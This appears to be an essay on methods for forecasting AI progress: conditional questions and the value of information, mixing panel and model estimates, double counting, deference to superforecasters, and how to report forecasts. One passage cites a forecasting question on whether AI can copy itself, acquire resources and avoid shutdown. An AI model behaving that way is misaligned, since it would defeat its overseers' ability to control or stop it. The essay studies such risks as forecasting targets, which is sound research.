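Conditional questions let a panel build a small model of its own. Suppose a panelist gives a 40% chance of AGI by 2040. She also thinks there is a 50% chance that AI will be able to complete month-long software projects by the end of 2028. She would raise her AGI forecast to 60% if it can and lower it to 20% if it can't. When 2028 ends, a reader can update the panelist's forecast without waiting for another survey.

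A good question of this kind has an uncertain answer that would change the forecast a lot. The answer to the question about month-long projects will move her forecast by 20 points either way. If some other event would raise her forecast to 95% but she gives it only a 1% chance, the answer to a question about that event would move her forecast by about 1.1 points on average, so the question is hardly worth asking. Researchers call this average effect the value of information.

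In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) tested whether interviews produce more informative questions than forecasting sites do. They asked 21 experts and three superforecasters which events would change their minds about AI causing human extinction by 2100, and wrote 75 questions from the answers. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how much it would change their forecasts of extinction. Among questions that resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions from two forecasting sites, though the exact ratio is unreliable with only eight raters. Even the most informative question, about AI causing large-scale deaths by 2050, had only about 6% of the value of learning whether AI causes extinction by 2100.

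Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* how the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 study looked for questions whose answers would bring sceptics and people concerned about AI risk closer together. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. For a typical pair of opponents, the answer would shrink the gap from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5 on average, a reduction of about 5%.

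Both studies concern catastrophe. Conditional questions should work better for dates, since progress in AI capabilities bears more directly on when AGI arrives than on whether it kills people. They may work less well for transformative AI than for AGI, because transformative AI also depends on how society responds. Both sides in the 2023 study thought AI would very probably outperform humans in over 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100 (90% among sceptics, 88% among the concerned). But the concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450.

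*Conditional forecasting as model parameterization* suggests that a forecaster can also use someone else's breakdown of the problem and fill in her own conditional probabilities, since correcting a flawed model is easier than inventing one.

### One mixture, and how double counting happens

Suppose a panel gives some AI milestone a 15% chance by 2030 and a model gives it 70%. With equal weights, the average is 42.5%, and the geometric mean of odds is about 39%. The weight given to each source matters far more than the choice between these two rules.

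| Weight on the model | Average of probabilities | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20.5% | 18.6% |
| 25% | 28.8% | 25.2% |
| 50% | 42.5% | 39.1% |
| 75% | 56.3% | 55.0% |
| 90% | 64.5% | 64.3% |

Shifting ten points of weight between panels and models changes the average by 5.5 points. Ideally, the weights would reflect how accurate each has been, but there are few cases where both produced forecasts for the same question at the same time.

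The two figures must also describe the same event under the same conditions. If the model's 70% is conditional on no deliberate slowdown, and the reader thinks there is a 20% chance of a slowdown that would delay the milestone past 2030, the model's unconditional figure is 56%. The equal-weight average then drops to 35.5%, a bigger change than switching rules would make.

Averaging a panel's estimate with a model's counts the model twice if the panelists have already read the model and moved towards it. Suppose the model's estimate is 70%, and the panelists would have said 5% on their own but said 15% after reading it. They moved 10 of the 65 points between 5% and 70%, so their answer already puts about 15% of its weight on the model. An equal average of 15% and 70% is 42.5%, which puts about 58% of the weight on the model. Averaging the panel's original 5% with the model's 70% would give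 37.5%, five points less.

One tournament team reported that its higher forecasts of spending followed Cotra, so the panel answers that Hadshar put into Cotra's model already reflected some of Cotra's own reasoning.

Panelists may also have read the model and found it unconvincing. In that case their 15% already reflects their objections, and a reader who combines it with the model's estimate is overruling them. She may have good reason to, but she should be aware of it. Organizers could measure how much weight panelists gave the model by collecting their forecasts before and after they read it.

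### How far a non-expert should defer

Some people think a non-expert should simply adopt the median of a good panel. If she picks a model or an expert instead, she will probably choose the most persuasive one or one she already agrees with, and she can't check the equations. Taking the median avoids that choice. Superforecasters have also earned some trust with accurate forecasts on other subjects, and Hadshar notes they may be less prone to groupthink than specialists. In the tournament they had months to think and prizes for good work.

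Opponents reply that this trust doesn't carry over to AI, because Todd found that superforecasters underestimated recent AI progress more than experts did. Medians also go out of date quickly. For example, LEAP's spring survey closed six months before METR's report on Anthropic changed the AI Futures forecasts.

A non-expert who defers to forecasters also has to choose which of their answers to adopt. The 2022 superforecasters put "advanced AI", which had to pass several tests, at 2060, but they gave AGI only a 13% chance by 2070. About 26% of them gave AGI even odds or better by 2070, while 38% agreed that it would arise within fifty years, by the end of 2072.

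If everybody defers to the group, medians also stop reflecting new evidence. Panelists already pay attention to each other. Rosenberg and colleagues found that one of the most informative questions for each side was whether its own peers would change their minds. The researchers think this is mostly sensible, since a change of mind among people one trusts suggests that new evidence has appeared. But somebody has to look at the evidence first, so people who answer a survey should give their independent impressions, even if they rely on the group's view when making decisions.

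For someone with no time to study AI, a panel is a better starting point than whichever model she happened to read about. She should use the panel's whole distribution, and she can improve on it without technical knowledge by adjusting for any condition attached to the forecast, checking how old the survey is, and moving the dates earlier if the panel has recently underestimated the pace of progress. Someone who can examine a model's inputs has reason to give that model substantial weight.

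### How to report the result

A reported forecast should include two points on the curve, the spread of opinion, the definition, any condition and the date of the survey. Adamczewski suggests summarising the merged 2023 survey data by giving the 20% and 80% years, with the range of opinion about each. For the 80% year, for example, the middle half of experts gave probabilities from 25% to 100%. If there is room for only one line, Adamczewski suggests saying that experts think full automation will most likely become feasible between 2048 and 2103, which gives readers a 55-year range instead of the single year 2073.

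Reports can also describe what would speed up or slow down AI progress. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes three possibilities for the years to 2030. Progress could slow because data or energy runs short, continue at its current rate, or speed up dramatically if AI starts to accelerate AI research. When such descriptions are combined with a panel's probabilities, readers learn both what to watch for and how likely it is.

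A combined forecast should be published with the estimates and weights behind it. For example, if a panel's estimate for transformative AI by 2030 is 15% and a model's is 70%, weighting them equally gives 42.5%. On its own, that figure sounds like the view of someone who is unsure. Publishing the two estimates and their weights lets readers see the disagreement and choose other weights.

A full report of one of the August forecasts could read: "In August 2026, Brendan Halstead gave a 60% chance that by January 2030 a leading AI company would rather lose its software engineers than its AI coding tools, and an 80% chance by January 2035. The forecast assumes that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. Halstead's model gave 70% and nearly 90% for the same dates. The three authors' median dates ranged from November 2027 to January 2030." A report written now would also need to say that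 in November all three authors moved their dates earlier.
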